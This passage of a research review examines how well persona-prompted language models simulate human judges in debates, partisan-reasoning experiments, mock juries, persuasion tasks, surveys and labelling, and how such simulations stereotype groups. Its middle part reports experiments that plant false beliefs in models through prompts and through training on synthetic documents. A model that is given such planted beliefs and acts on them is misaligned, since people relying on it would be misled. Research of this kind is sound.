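A difference between the two final prompts may have contributed. After a debate, the prompt included the model's own earlier verdict and an instruction to take it into account. After a consultancy, it referred only to the general belief. Judges may well change their first answer less often when they can see it, and Claude did reverse fewer verdicts after debate. But this can't explain why erroneous judges gave up correct answers, since the earlier verdict in their prompt was the correct one.

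After debate, people's average confidence rating rose from 58 to 68, while Claude's fell from 85 to 81. Claude's confidence fell even among grounded judges, whose accuracy went up slightly.

### How much depends on the model

The other commercial models received the same prompts and debates but produced quite different results. The last column gives the share of their wrong verdicts that erroneous judges corrected.

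| Judge | Erroneous | Grounded | Group gap | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% → 44.4% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 42 → 26 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% → 26.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 72 → 68 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% | 93 → 80 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 78 → 85 | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% → 7.6% | 99.0% → 100% | 93 → 92 | 6% |
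| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 70 → 94 | 4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human change. Its judges with false beliefs gained 17 points, about as many as the 143 people with false beliefs did. But they started at 3.5% and ended at 20%, less than half the human level, and all seven of their initially correct verdicts became wrong. GPT-4o came closest to people in how often it corrected an error. No model narrowed the gap as much as people did, and every model still had a gap of at least 68 points after the debate.

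GPT-5.2 is the oddest case. With no belief in its prompt, it was the only commercial model whose accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 84.8% to 90.4%. But with a false belief, it lost 28 of its 33 correct verdicts and corrected only 6 of 165 wrong ones. Newer models may follow the role more faithfully, but five models are far too few to show a trend, and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed.

### Small open models and the order of the arguments

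Debate did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the three open models, with or without an assigned belief. Among Qwen judges given false beliefs, accuracy fell from 45% to 14% after debate, adding to the effect of the prompt. Llama and Gemma look more human at first sight, because debate narrowed the accuracy gap between judges given true beliefs and those given false ones. Llama's gap narrowed from 56 points to 38, as accuracy rose from 25% to 33% for judges given false beliefs and fell from 81% to 70% for those given true ones. Gemma's gap narrowed from 66 points to 45.

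The gap narrows because these models favored whichever argument came first, a tendency that has little to do with belief. The accuracy of Gemma's grounded judges rose from 77% to 95% when the correct side went first and fell to 29% when it went second. With the correct side second, Llama's grounded judges fell to 54% and Qwen's to 59%. Even with no belief in its prompt, Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side went first and 42% when it went second. A judge that tends to pick the first argument is right about half the time when the order is balanced, so the accuracy of both groups moves towards 50% and the gap closes. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

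Gemma's confidence ratings stayed between 93 and 100 in every condition, even where its accuracy collapsed.

### Staying in character and changing one's mind

Carro and colleagues caution that their prompts instruct judges both to stay in character and to revise their view, so a false belief may survive a debate because the judge is obeying the prompt rather than because the arguments are weak. The final prompt also instructs the judge to set aside its general knowledge. The human judges had no such instructions.

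The ban on general knowledge probably matters as much as the conflict. A participant who vaguely thinks that supersonic airliners never existed may read the word "Concorde" and remember a photograph. The debate gives her a fact she lacked or had forgotten. The model already knows about Concorde but is prompted to judge as if it did not. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

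Other research supports the suspicion that models follow a prompted belief without holding it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On simple questions, the model treated the false fact as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers. When it went along with the fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. The researchers also decoded the model's middle-layer activations into words, and found terms such as "false" and "wrong" far more often than when the prompt contained no fact. Training the model on documents about ten thousand other invented facts raised the share of answers that treated the prompted fact as its own knowledge from 9% to 86%.

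*Believe It or Not* (2025) compared prompting with training more directly, using 20 system prompts per false fact, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to be as convincing as possible. According to Sutradhar and Roger, only training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that carried over to related questions, survived challenges and looked like real knowledge inside the model. Neither study used personas or debates, and an 8-billion-parameter model may behave differently from GPT-5.2. But if a prompted belief is mostly an instruction, a debate can only change how the model weighs it against other instructions, and can't change it in the way a debate changes a person's belief.

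The wording of the role also matters. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments with human labels of whether real arguments had changed someone's mind, and every model showed only slight agreement with the labels. All the models were harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as an outside observer than when they played the person whose mind might change. Carro and colleagues used the first person throughout, so their erroneous judges were stubborn even in the framing that made models easier to persuade in the 2026 paper.

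The caveat limits what these results show about the models' abilities. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did correct some false beliefs under the same prompts, so the instructions don't prevent correction, though other wording might lead to more of it. The reason a simulated judge doesn't revise its belief matters less to a researcher who wants to predict how people respond.

To copy the human judges more closely, the prompt would need to do more than state a belief. Participants in the debate condition rated their confidence in their first verdict at 58 out of 100 on average, but the prompt states the belief without doubt. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* gave each of its 391 simulated participants the real person's initial stance, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality answers, then showed the real and simulated participants the same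 three messages from peers. With that design, researchers could prompt a model to hold a belief weakly when the person it simulates does.

### Why accuracy ended near the human level

The two debate studies seem to disagree about how accurate simulated judges are, though both used GPT-4o. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o with personas was right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without personas. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-4o with an assigned belief was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people and 84.8% for GPT-4o without one. Accuracy was about 9 points higher with personas in the first study and about 24 points lower with assigned beliefs in the second.

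Most of the loss in accuracy follows from the design, because half of the simulated judges received a false belief that bears directly on the answer. If judges follow their beliefs on a share a of the claims, those with true beliefs are right on a and those with false beliefs on 1 − a. The average is (a + 1 − a) / 2, or 50%, however capable the model is. Claude's two groups were right 93.4% and 8.1% of the time, an average of 50.8%. People averaged 57.6%, with their two groups right 70.2% and 44.4% of the time. The averages are close, but accuracy differed far more between Claude's two groups than between the human groups.

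Rahman and colleagues' personas didn't tie belief to the answer in this way. Their mainstream and skeptical participants started with similar accuracy, 64.2% and 62.0%, so a model that took on a skeptic's opinions had little accuracy to lose. Their prompt told the judge to determine the truth, while Carro and colleagues told theirs to set general knowledge aside. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could also cite reference documents, which gave the judge evidence beyond the debaters' own claims. Carro and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the assigned belief overrides what the model learned in training. That fits the figures for GPT-4o, but no experiment has varied the strength of the belief while keeping the claims and debates the same.

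## Controlled tests of partisan reasoning in persona-prompted models

A judge's verdict in an AI debate depends on many things besides the judge's convictions, such as how well each side argues. Political scientists measure partisan bias more directly by showing people the same evidence under different party labels, or showing it to people with opposite loyalties, and comparing their reactions. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, with and without personas.

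These tests check for a bias called motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, describe two goals a reader can have. A reader with an accuracy goal judges a policy by the quality of the arguments, while one with a directional goal interprets the arguments to reach the conclusion she already wants, such as the position of her party's leaders. Experimenters can strengthen the directional goal by telling people they will have to justify their party affiliation, which makes them give the party more weight. Telling people they will have to justify their opinion is meant to strengthen the accuracy goal, so that they give the arguments more weight.

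### Direction, size and items

A simulated bias can resemble a human one in direction, in size, or in the items on which it appears. Suppose Ann is a committed conservative who reads 20 equally sound studies of gun control, ten that suit her views and ten that don't. She accepts 6 of the studies that suit her views and 5 of the others, so her bias is 10 percentage points. A simulation that accepts 9 and 4 is biased in the same direction, but five times as strongly. Another simulation accepts 6 and 5, as Ann does, but they may not be the same studies she accepted.

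Getting the direction of an effect right is enough to predict which group will resist a message, but forecasting how many people will resist it also requires getting the size right. Only a match on the items would justify using the simulation in Ann's place.

A persona can also give a model a bias that the people it represents do not have. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested whether personas change how well models solve reasoning problems unrelated to the persona's identity. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person, and biased assumptions about disability appeared on 96% of the datasets. A physical disability does not make people worse at such problems. The paper reports effects of this kind across personas, datasets and models, though all the models date from 2023 or earlier.

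### Party labels and political arguments

Pate and colleagues reran four experiments on American politics, published between 2013 and 2016, with ten models from five companies.

| Topic | What the experimenters varied | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | Which party backed it; whether participants expected to justify their party loyalty or their opinion | Expecting to justify party loyalty moved opinions towards the party |
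| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Scientific information, politicized versions of it, warnings and corrections | Politicized information lowered support; warnings and corrections raised it again |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | Strength of the arguments; whether the parties were polarized | People followed their party only when they read that the parties were polarized |
| Tax cuts and an education bill | Party endorsements, polarization, personal stakes | All three affected support and ratings of the arguments |

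The human experiments had 8,558 participants. Pate and colleagues asked each model for 3,574 answers, at least 44 per condition, and gave it no persona in the main experiment. Where the original results were split by party, the researchers compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left.

Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of conditions and checks whether people and the model rank the two in the same order:

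tau = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the model's support rises and falls across conditions exactly as people's does, and 0 means no relation. Pate and colleagues could compute 22 such comparisons. Only three were positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. No model did well in more than one experiment.

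Another 18 comparisons were impossible because a model declined to answer too often in at least one condition. Refusals varied by condition. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku declined only when the prompt invoked party loyalty. In the experiment on oil drilling and the DREAM Act, six of the ten models often declined in the control condition, where they read no arguments. A researcher who drops the refusals therefore loses some of the conditions the experiment was designed to compare.

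Pate and colleagues then added personas, but only in the experiment on fracking and nanotubes, the only one with usable published demographics. Each persona had ten traits, including gender, race, age, income, party, strength of party loyalty, ideology and interest in energy politics, drawn to match the original sample. The personas changed the models' answers, but the answers still didn't follow the human pattern, and every tau was below 0.24. The 12 conditions form 66 pairs, so at a tau of 0.24 a model would rank about 41 pairs as people do and 25 the opposite way, if there were no ties.

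This is weaker evidence against personas than it may appear. With so few conditions, even a moderate resemblance can fail a significance test, as GPT-4o mini's 0.50 did without a persona. The experiment also contrasts science with politicized science, and does not show a Republican persona a bill that Republicans back. The energy experiment would test that better, but its participants' demographics are unpublished.

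Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 papers reporting that personas do induce something like motivated reasoning. Dash and colleagues assigned models traits such as party and gender, and Cho and colleagues assigned an occupation and a goal. These results can be compatible with those of Pate and colleagues. A Republican persona may answer further to the right in every condition, as real Republicans would, but not respond as they do to the endorsements and warnings that widen or narrow the partisan gap.

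Asking models to reason before answering made their responses more coherent but no more like people's. In the experiment on drilling and the DREAM Act, people supported a policy more in the conditions where they rated the arguments for it as stronger (a tau of 0.79). For GPT-4o mini, this tau was 0.53, and it rose to 0.79 when the prompt asked for reasoning first. But the match between the model's support and people's support fell in the three experiments where the comparison is possible, including a drop from 0.50 to 0.09 on fracking and nanotubes.

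### Simulated jurors

Jury trials are a natural setting for studying identity bias because lawyers already assume that jurors' backgrounds affect verdicts, and some rehearse cases in front of simulated jurors. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested 20 models as jurors on 500 invented criminal cases.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote twelve juror personas, each with a one-line profile, a few sentences of background, and an ideology score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). One persona, scored +3, is a 28-year-old law firm assistant in Chicago who has attended Black Lives Matter protests. Every model judged every case as each of the twelve jurors, with the persona in the system prompt.

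GPT-5.4 also wrote the cases, and a practicing lawyer reviewed them. The facts and the evidence within a case never changed. Wu varied two other things:

- The defendant's background. One defendant fits a common stereotype, such as a poor Black woman of 37. The other contradicts it, such as a rich and educated Black woman of the same age.
- The defendant's statement. In half of the versions the juror also reads about 15 sentences in which the defendant explains, apologizes or asks for sympathy.

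The juror then chose a charge from a list or acquitted. A legal expert had scored each charge for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15. Wu counts 432,000 decisions, although the full design would give 480,000.

Across the models, conservative jurors chose more severe charges than neutral ones, and neutral jurors more severe charges than liberal ones. Jurors also favored defendants like themselves. Wu gave each defendant an affinity score, on the same scale, for whether conservatives or liberals would sympathize more, and multiplied the two scores:

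background fit = juror's ideology × defendant's affinity

A liberal juror at +3 has a fit of +12 with a defendant at +4, while a conservative juror at −3 has a fit of −12 with the same defendant. For most models, the defendant's statement reduced the severity of the verdict more when the fit was better, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. One simulated juror explained that, as a father and small-business owner, he trusted the defendant.

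Wu used no data from real jurors. The ideology effect runs in the same direction as in the human research Wu cites, in which conservative jurors convict more readily, but there is no human figure to compare its size with. Wu asked 12 Americans without legal training to judge 25 of the cases, but nearly all of them placed themselves near the political center, so their judgments could not show an ideology gap.

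The design also makes the effect hard to interpret. A single model, GPT-5.4, wrote the defendants to fit or contradict stereotypes, predicted which side would sympathize with them, and wrote the jurors after being instructed to make some more prejudiced than others. The jurors' prompt also stated that their background might affect their decision. An expert trained in sociology corrected 51 of the affinity scores, which makes the stereotypes more plausible but doesn't make them true of real people. With scores spread evenly over the scale, only about three of the twelve personas are strong conservatives, so the hundreds of thousands of verdicts depend on how GPT-5.4 described those three. Other models evidently encode similar stereotypes, since they play these personas consistently.

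The small human sample is more useful for measuring the effect of the defendant's statement, which does not depend on ideology. Hearing the statement made people's verdicts harsher by 0.29 points on average, often because they took remorse for an admission of guilt. On the same 25 cases, 16 of the 20 models also became harsher, by 0.11 to 0.92 points, and the other four became more lenient, by up to 0.50. Only four of those 16 came within 0.05 points of the human change, and even they may match it by luck, because twelve people are too few to estimate it precisely.

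The models agreed less about the reasons. More emotional statements led people to give milder verdicts, and more remorseful ones led them to give harsher verdicts. Remorse made some models milder and others (Grok 4.3 and a few GPT models) harsher, but made no difference for half of the models. Wu reports averages over the 25 cases, which cannot show whether a model changed its verdict on the same cases as people did.

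### People and their simulations on the same arguments

Two 2026 papers mentioned earlier do compare verdicts item by item. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark the replies that changed their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had persuaded the post's author and one that had not. Eight models then played the author. The only information they had about the author was the post, which served as a detailed belief persona.

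Because half of the replies had succeeded, a coin flip would be wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, which gives a kappa (the chance-corrected agreement described earlier) of between 0.08 and 0.18. They erred in different ways:

| Model | Persuaded when the person was not | Unpersuaded when the person was | Replies that persuaded the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.6% | 8.0% | 80% |
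| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.8% | 21.7% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 13.4% | 30.9% | 33% |

The first two columns are shares of all judgments, and the last is calculated from them. MiniMax-M2.5's simulated authors changed their minds exactly as often as people did, but the model misjudged 43.5% of the replies. It would have seemed an excellent stand-in based on that rate of change alone.

Models and people disagreed partly because they responded to different things. New material made a reply more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models, which favored replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. People were also more receptive to emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of the human authors and 24% of the simulated ones, though only 1% of replies were of this kind. Appeals to expertise or personal experience tended to work better on the models. The models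 agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so a panel of models would not correct these errors. Agreement between models and people did not depend on whether the post was about a fact, a value or a policy.

The human labels are noisy because an author who ignored a reply may have been persuaded later in the conversation, or may have conceded part of the point without marking it. No simulation could reach a kappa of 1 on such data, but noise alone seems unlikely to explain values this low.

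*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* avoided this problem by asking people for their views before and after they read three comments. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, and participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale. When the prompts included participants' real starting views, five of the six main models gave final ratings that were, on average, not significantly higher or lower than those of the people they simulated.

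Models that matched people closely on average could still make large errors about individuals. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference from people, 0.01 points, because its errors in the two directions canceled out. Its typical error in predicting an individual's final view was 0.82 points, larger than any other model's except Llama-3.3-70B's. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest typical error, at 0.64 points. Newer or larger models were not reliably better, and adding demographic and personality traits to the prompt had no consistent effect.

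Most models changed their views often and by a single point, while people more often kept their view and moved further when they did change it. Models generally gave too many neutral final answers and too few extreme ones. This is a particular problem for simulating strong believers, because a model that moves everybody towards the middle will make committed people look persuadable. The researchers also warn of "simulation drift" in simulations with several rounds. Each round starts from the simulated views that the previous round produced, so the starting points move away from real ones even if the first round used real data.

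### When the persona disagrees with the model

Training inclines a model towards some claims and against others before a persona prompt assigns it a view. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these inclinations distort judgments of quality. They assembled 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, some subjective, some false and some expressing harmful stereotypes. They then had 15 models rate how persuasive each argument was on a scale from 1 to 7.

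The clearest cases are single sentences that give no reasons. The claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 got a 1. With "cannot" in place of "can", it got a 6, and the model praised its reliance on evidence, though it contained none. Human raters gave both sentences a 1. For false and harmful claims, every model rated the denial above the claim, by up to 3.4 points. Instructing the models to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement did not fix this, and it widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions. In 88% of the inflated scores whose reasoning was examined, the model had noticed the missing evidence and given a high score anyway.

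A true sentence may simply be more convincing than a false one. To separate belief from truth, the researchers invented a character, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom nothing is true or false, and trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising Anvik. The model's rating of the bare statement that Anvik is smart rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most extreme examples, and the average shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. The results show that training on one side of a question is enough to change how a model rates arguments about it.

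The same thing happened when the models judged debates. Seven models scored pairs of identically structured speeches, one on the true side of a question and one on the false side. On claims about harmful stereotypes, the true side scored 2.2 points higher with Gemma-2-9B, 2.1 points higher with GPT-4o mini and 0.4 points higher with OLMo-3. When the prompt asked OLMo-3 to reason first, the gap grew to 2.9 points.

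Zahraei and colleagues did not test personas, but their results suggest what to expect when a persona's views oppose the model's. Suppose a persona moves ratings by 2 points towards its own side and training moves them by 1 point towards the scientific consensus. If the two effects add up, a mainstream judge favors the consensus argument by 3 points and a skeptical judge favors the skeptical argument by only 1. Real mainstream and skeptical judges with equally strong convictions would each favor their own side by 2 points. The gap between the groups is 4 points in both cases, so measuring only the gap would not reveal that both simulated groups lean too far towards the consensus.

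A prompt can outweigh most of this inclination, since the commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested followed assigned false beliefs almost as often as true ones before the debate. Carro and colleagues asked models to take a particular perspective, whereas Zahraei and colleagues asked them to take none. Models may be better at taking a side on request than at being neutral, although the two papers used different tasks and mostly different models.

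Political views raise the same difficulty, because most models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models on 20 role-played dilemmas, such as a friend's plea to support a sanctuary city, without assigning the models a party. On a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. Other models scored the answers and gave a deliberately balanced one 15.5, so the real leftward lean is probably smaller than these averages. Even a smaller lean would mean that a conservative persona has to move a typical model further from its default than a liberal persona does.

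Taubenfeld and colleagues gave an early report of models failing to do this in 2024. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, they found that models' own social biases overrode their assigned ideological positions in simulated political debates. Some newer models have the opposite problem. GPT-5.2 kept nearly all of its assigned false beliefs after debates that changed many people's minds, and the conservative jurors in Wu's experiment remained harsher than the liberal ones across 20 models. But the false beliefs were about technologies rather than politics, and each simulated juror answered without discussion, so neither result shows whether a newer model would hold a conservative position through a long political argument.

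## Surveys and labelling tasks: real groups or stereotypes

Opinion surveys measure what people already think, without presenting any arguments. Predicting survey answers is an easier test for a simulated judge than judging a debate, but it is important because a judge that starts with opinions its human counterpart does not hold cannot show how that person would react to an argument. Surveys also provide far more human data than debates do, because thousands of people have answered hundreds of questions and the records include their age, party, income and other details. Labelling tasks, in which people judge, for example, whether a social media post is toxic, provide similar records of individual judgments.

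Polling firms are interested in simulated respondents because so few people answer pollsters. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, and that Gallup has begun to research simulated respondents.

### Comparing a simulated group with a real one

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 Pew Research survey questions and the answers of 60 American demographic groups. They put the same multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, then compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the distribution of answers in each group.

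Their measure takes the order of the answers into account. If most people choose "a great deal", a model that chooses "a fair amount" is closer than one that chooses "not at all". The Wasserstein distance W captures this as the least probability one has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. With N ordered answers, W is at most N − 1, so Santurkar and colleagues define:

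alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, while the model always chooses the first. Matching the group means moving 30% of the model's probability one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, so W = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, and the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that never varies its answer can therefore still score fairly well.

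On most topics, the models' default answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but only modestly. It did not fix the problem for the groups that every model represented badly, such as people over 65, Mormons and the widowed.

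Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT the traits of 7,530 real participants in the American National Election Study, including age, race, income, ideology and party. The model rated how warmly each person felt towards social and political groups, from 0 to 100. Its average ratings were close to the real ones. This accuracy depended mostly on the political traits in the prompt.

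However, the simulated answers varied less than the real ones, and their relation to people's traits was often wrong. Political scientists study such relations with regression, which estimates, for example, how much warmer older people feel towards a group than otherwise similar younger people. Of the estimates from simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the real ones, and 32% of those (roughly 15% of all the estimates) pointed in the opposite direction. Small changes in the prompt also changed the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results in April and July 2023.

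Accurate averages may also reflect facts that the model learned in training. Verasight cites an article in which a model reproduced the 2020 presidential result state by state, with a correlation above 0.9. Those results are public, so this is weak evidence that the model can forecast opinions nobody has polled. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put questions that pollsters and market researchers had submitted for the study to 2,000 American adults and a matched simulated sample. The simulated sample failed to reproduce people's answers on both political and non-political questions. Verasight published the report and sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in this result, although the result agrees with the academic studies.

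Newer models still have these problems. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, simulated 1,052 American adults and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. When the prompt contained only demographic traits, the simulated average for a question was typically off by 0.31 standard deviations, and the spread of simulated answers was 70% of the real spread.

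### Predicting one person's answers

A simulation can match a group without matching its individual members, so the same researchers checked how often each simulation's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions matched those of the person it represented. Simulations given demographic traits matched 60.4% of the time. Random guessing would match 35% of the time, and always choosing the sample's most common answer to each question would match 59.3% of the time, so the traits added about one percentage point over the most common answer.

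The researchers also had the model answer with no information about the person, which gave its idea of how a typical American would answer. In a subset of 200 people, the demographic simulations agreed with these generic answers 75% of the time, but with the answers of the people they represented only 61% of the time.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as people at predicting a person's survey answers from the same profile. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave GPT-4 the profile of a real OpinionQA participant and a question with two possible answers, and asked which answer that person had given. GPT-4 was right 63% of the time. On a subset of 300 cases, it was right 62.3% of the time, while the majority vote of three crowd workers who read the same profiles was right 63.3% of the time. Dong and colleagues call the problem persona sparsity, meaning that the traits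 in the prompt often have little bearing on the question. For example, knowing a person's job is almost no help in predicting which drinks she likes.

Tests with shortened profiles support this. With only the least useful trait, GPT-4 was right 59% of the time, so the rest of the profile added between four and five percentage points. GPT-4's certainty ratings also reflected, to some extent, whether it had enough information. It rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100 for 480 of the 3,015 questions and was right on 80% of them. With only the least useful trait, it was that certain about just ten questions. The weaker GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when it was confident.

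All the models did well on one dataset, where GPT-4 reached 95%. Each question in it paired one answer that clearly fitted the profile with one that did not, so the model only had to check a text against a description. The high score is therefore little evidence that models can predict a person's opinions, just as a model's verdict is little evidence of judgment when its belief persona already contains that verdict.

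Labelling tasks are harder still, because personal traits have so little influence on the labels. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this influence with a regression that separates the effect of the rater's traits from the effect of the text:

share explained by traits = variance due to traits / total variance of the labels

In ten datasets on matters such as toxicity, politeness and irony, the raters' recorded traits together explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in the labels. For votes in the 2012 presidential election, the figure was 72%. Differences between the texts explained much more of the variation in the labels than the raters' traits did, but in every dataset neither explained a good part of it.

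Adding the rater's traits to the prompt improved predictions only modestly, and sometimes not at all. GPT-4's predictions accounted for 56% of the variance in one set of toxicity ratings without a persona and 53% with one. For irony ratings, adding a persona raised the figure from 3% to 5%. Personas helped most on texts where many raters disagreed, but only slightly.

Hu and Collier then tried survey questions that depend on personal traits to varying degrees. The persona-prompted models did better on questions where traits better predicted people's answers, and the best model captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the human answers could explain. A persona should thus work better for verdicts on a party's signature policy than for judgments about rudeness. Before paying for a large simulation, researchers can collect a few human verdicts and run the regression to see how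 well traits predict answers on their own task.

### Measuring caricature

A model that lacks information could miss at random, or it could fill the gap with a stereotype. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, propose a test for stereotyping in written text. A caricature, in their definition, makes its subject recognizable (individuation) and overstates what sets that subject apart (exaggeration). Their test applies to the reasons a simulated judge writes rather than to its true-or-false verdict. For a nonbinary persona and the topic of computers, it works as follows:

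1. The model writes 100 comments about computers as a nonbinary person. It also writes comments about computers as simply "a person", and comments as a nonbinary person with no topic given.
2. A classifier learns to tell the nonbinary persona's comments about computers from those of "a person". If it does no better than chance on new comments, there is no caricature.
3. Otherwise, the researchers find the words that distinguish the persona's comments without a topic from the topic's comments without a persona. They turn the words into lists of numbers, average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, V, that points from the topic towards the persona.
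4. They measure how closely each set of comments points along V, using cosine similarity (written s), and rescale the result.

exaggeration = [s(persona on topic) − s(anyone on topic)] / [s(persona, no topic) − s(anyone on topic)]

If the three similarities are 0.2 for the nonbinary persona on computers, −0.2 for "a person" on computers and 0.3 for the nonbinary persona with no topic, the score is (0.2 − (−0.2)) / (0.3 − (−0.2)) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the persona's comments resemble anyone's comments about computers, and a score of 1 means they are as much about the persona's identity as they would be with no topic. GPT-4's nonbinary persona did drift from computers to identity issues.

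Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas with GPT-4 in two settings, an online forum and an interview. The conservative, nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were among the most exaggerated in both settings, and the male and female personas were among the least. Caricature was greater on general topics, such as health, than on specific ones, and greater on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. This is mildly encouraging for simulated judges, which usually rule on specific, disputed claims.

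The test uses no human text, so it measures exaggeration relative to the model's own default comments. A simulation can also contain stereotypes and still get a low caricature score, as happened when GPT-4's simulated women praised vacuum cleaners and wrote about housework.

### Outsiders' views and flattened groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared models with 3,200 people across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Members of a group answered open questions for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 also answered as members. If a model represents a group's own perspective accurately, its answers should resemble the members' answers more than the outsiders' imitations.

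Models asked to play a member of a group often answered more like outsiders than like members. The researchers tested four models on six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons per question for each group. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On two questions about politics, they were significantly closer to the outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. GPT-4, playing someone with impaired vision, explained its view of immigration by saying it could not see pictures of crowds at the border.

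The models also gave less varied answers than people on almost every measure. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers to each question into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. When asked about life as a nonbinary person, the models kept describing how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Real nonbinary participants described more complicated situations. One, for example, used both "he" and "they".

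Wang and colleagues also used labelling tasks, in which participants judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote one more positively. On these tasks they found little sign that the models answered more like outsiders than like members of the group being portrayed. Neither real identities nor personas changed the answers much, which agrees with Hu and Collier's finding that traits explain little of the variation in labels.

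### When 70% of a group hold the party's line

A model given a political persona can produce a simple stereotype by stating the party's position every time. In an invented example, 70 of 100 members of party A support a policy, as do 30 of 100 members of party B. The table compares the real members of party A with three ways of simulating them, assuming that the simulation of party B makes equal errors in the opposite direction.

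| | Real members | Always follows the party | Random, 70 to 30 | Knows some dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support in party A | 70% | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| Answers that match the person's | n/a | 70% | 58% | 85% |
| Chance that two members disagree | 42% | 0% | 42% | 38% |
| Gap between the parties | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points | 50 points |

The persona that always follows its party overstates support by 30 points, makes the gap between the parties two and a half times its real size, and leaves out everyone who disagrees with their party. Yet it matches 70% of individuals, while the random simulation, which gets the group exactly right, matches 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). A researcher who chose between the two by individual accuracy would pick the stereotype. The national average doesn't reveal the error either, because it is 50% both in reality and in the simulation.

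The last column shows why more information about each person helps. This simulation identifies 20 of the 30 dissenters and mistakes 5 of the 70 loyal members for dissenters. It predicts individual answers more accurately than the stereotype does and comes much closer to the real group.

The error grows when a judge rules on several issues. If 70% of members hold the party's line on each of five unrelated issues, only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, hold it on all five. Real opinions within a party are somewhat related, so the true share would be higher, but the stereotyped persona implies 100%.

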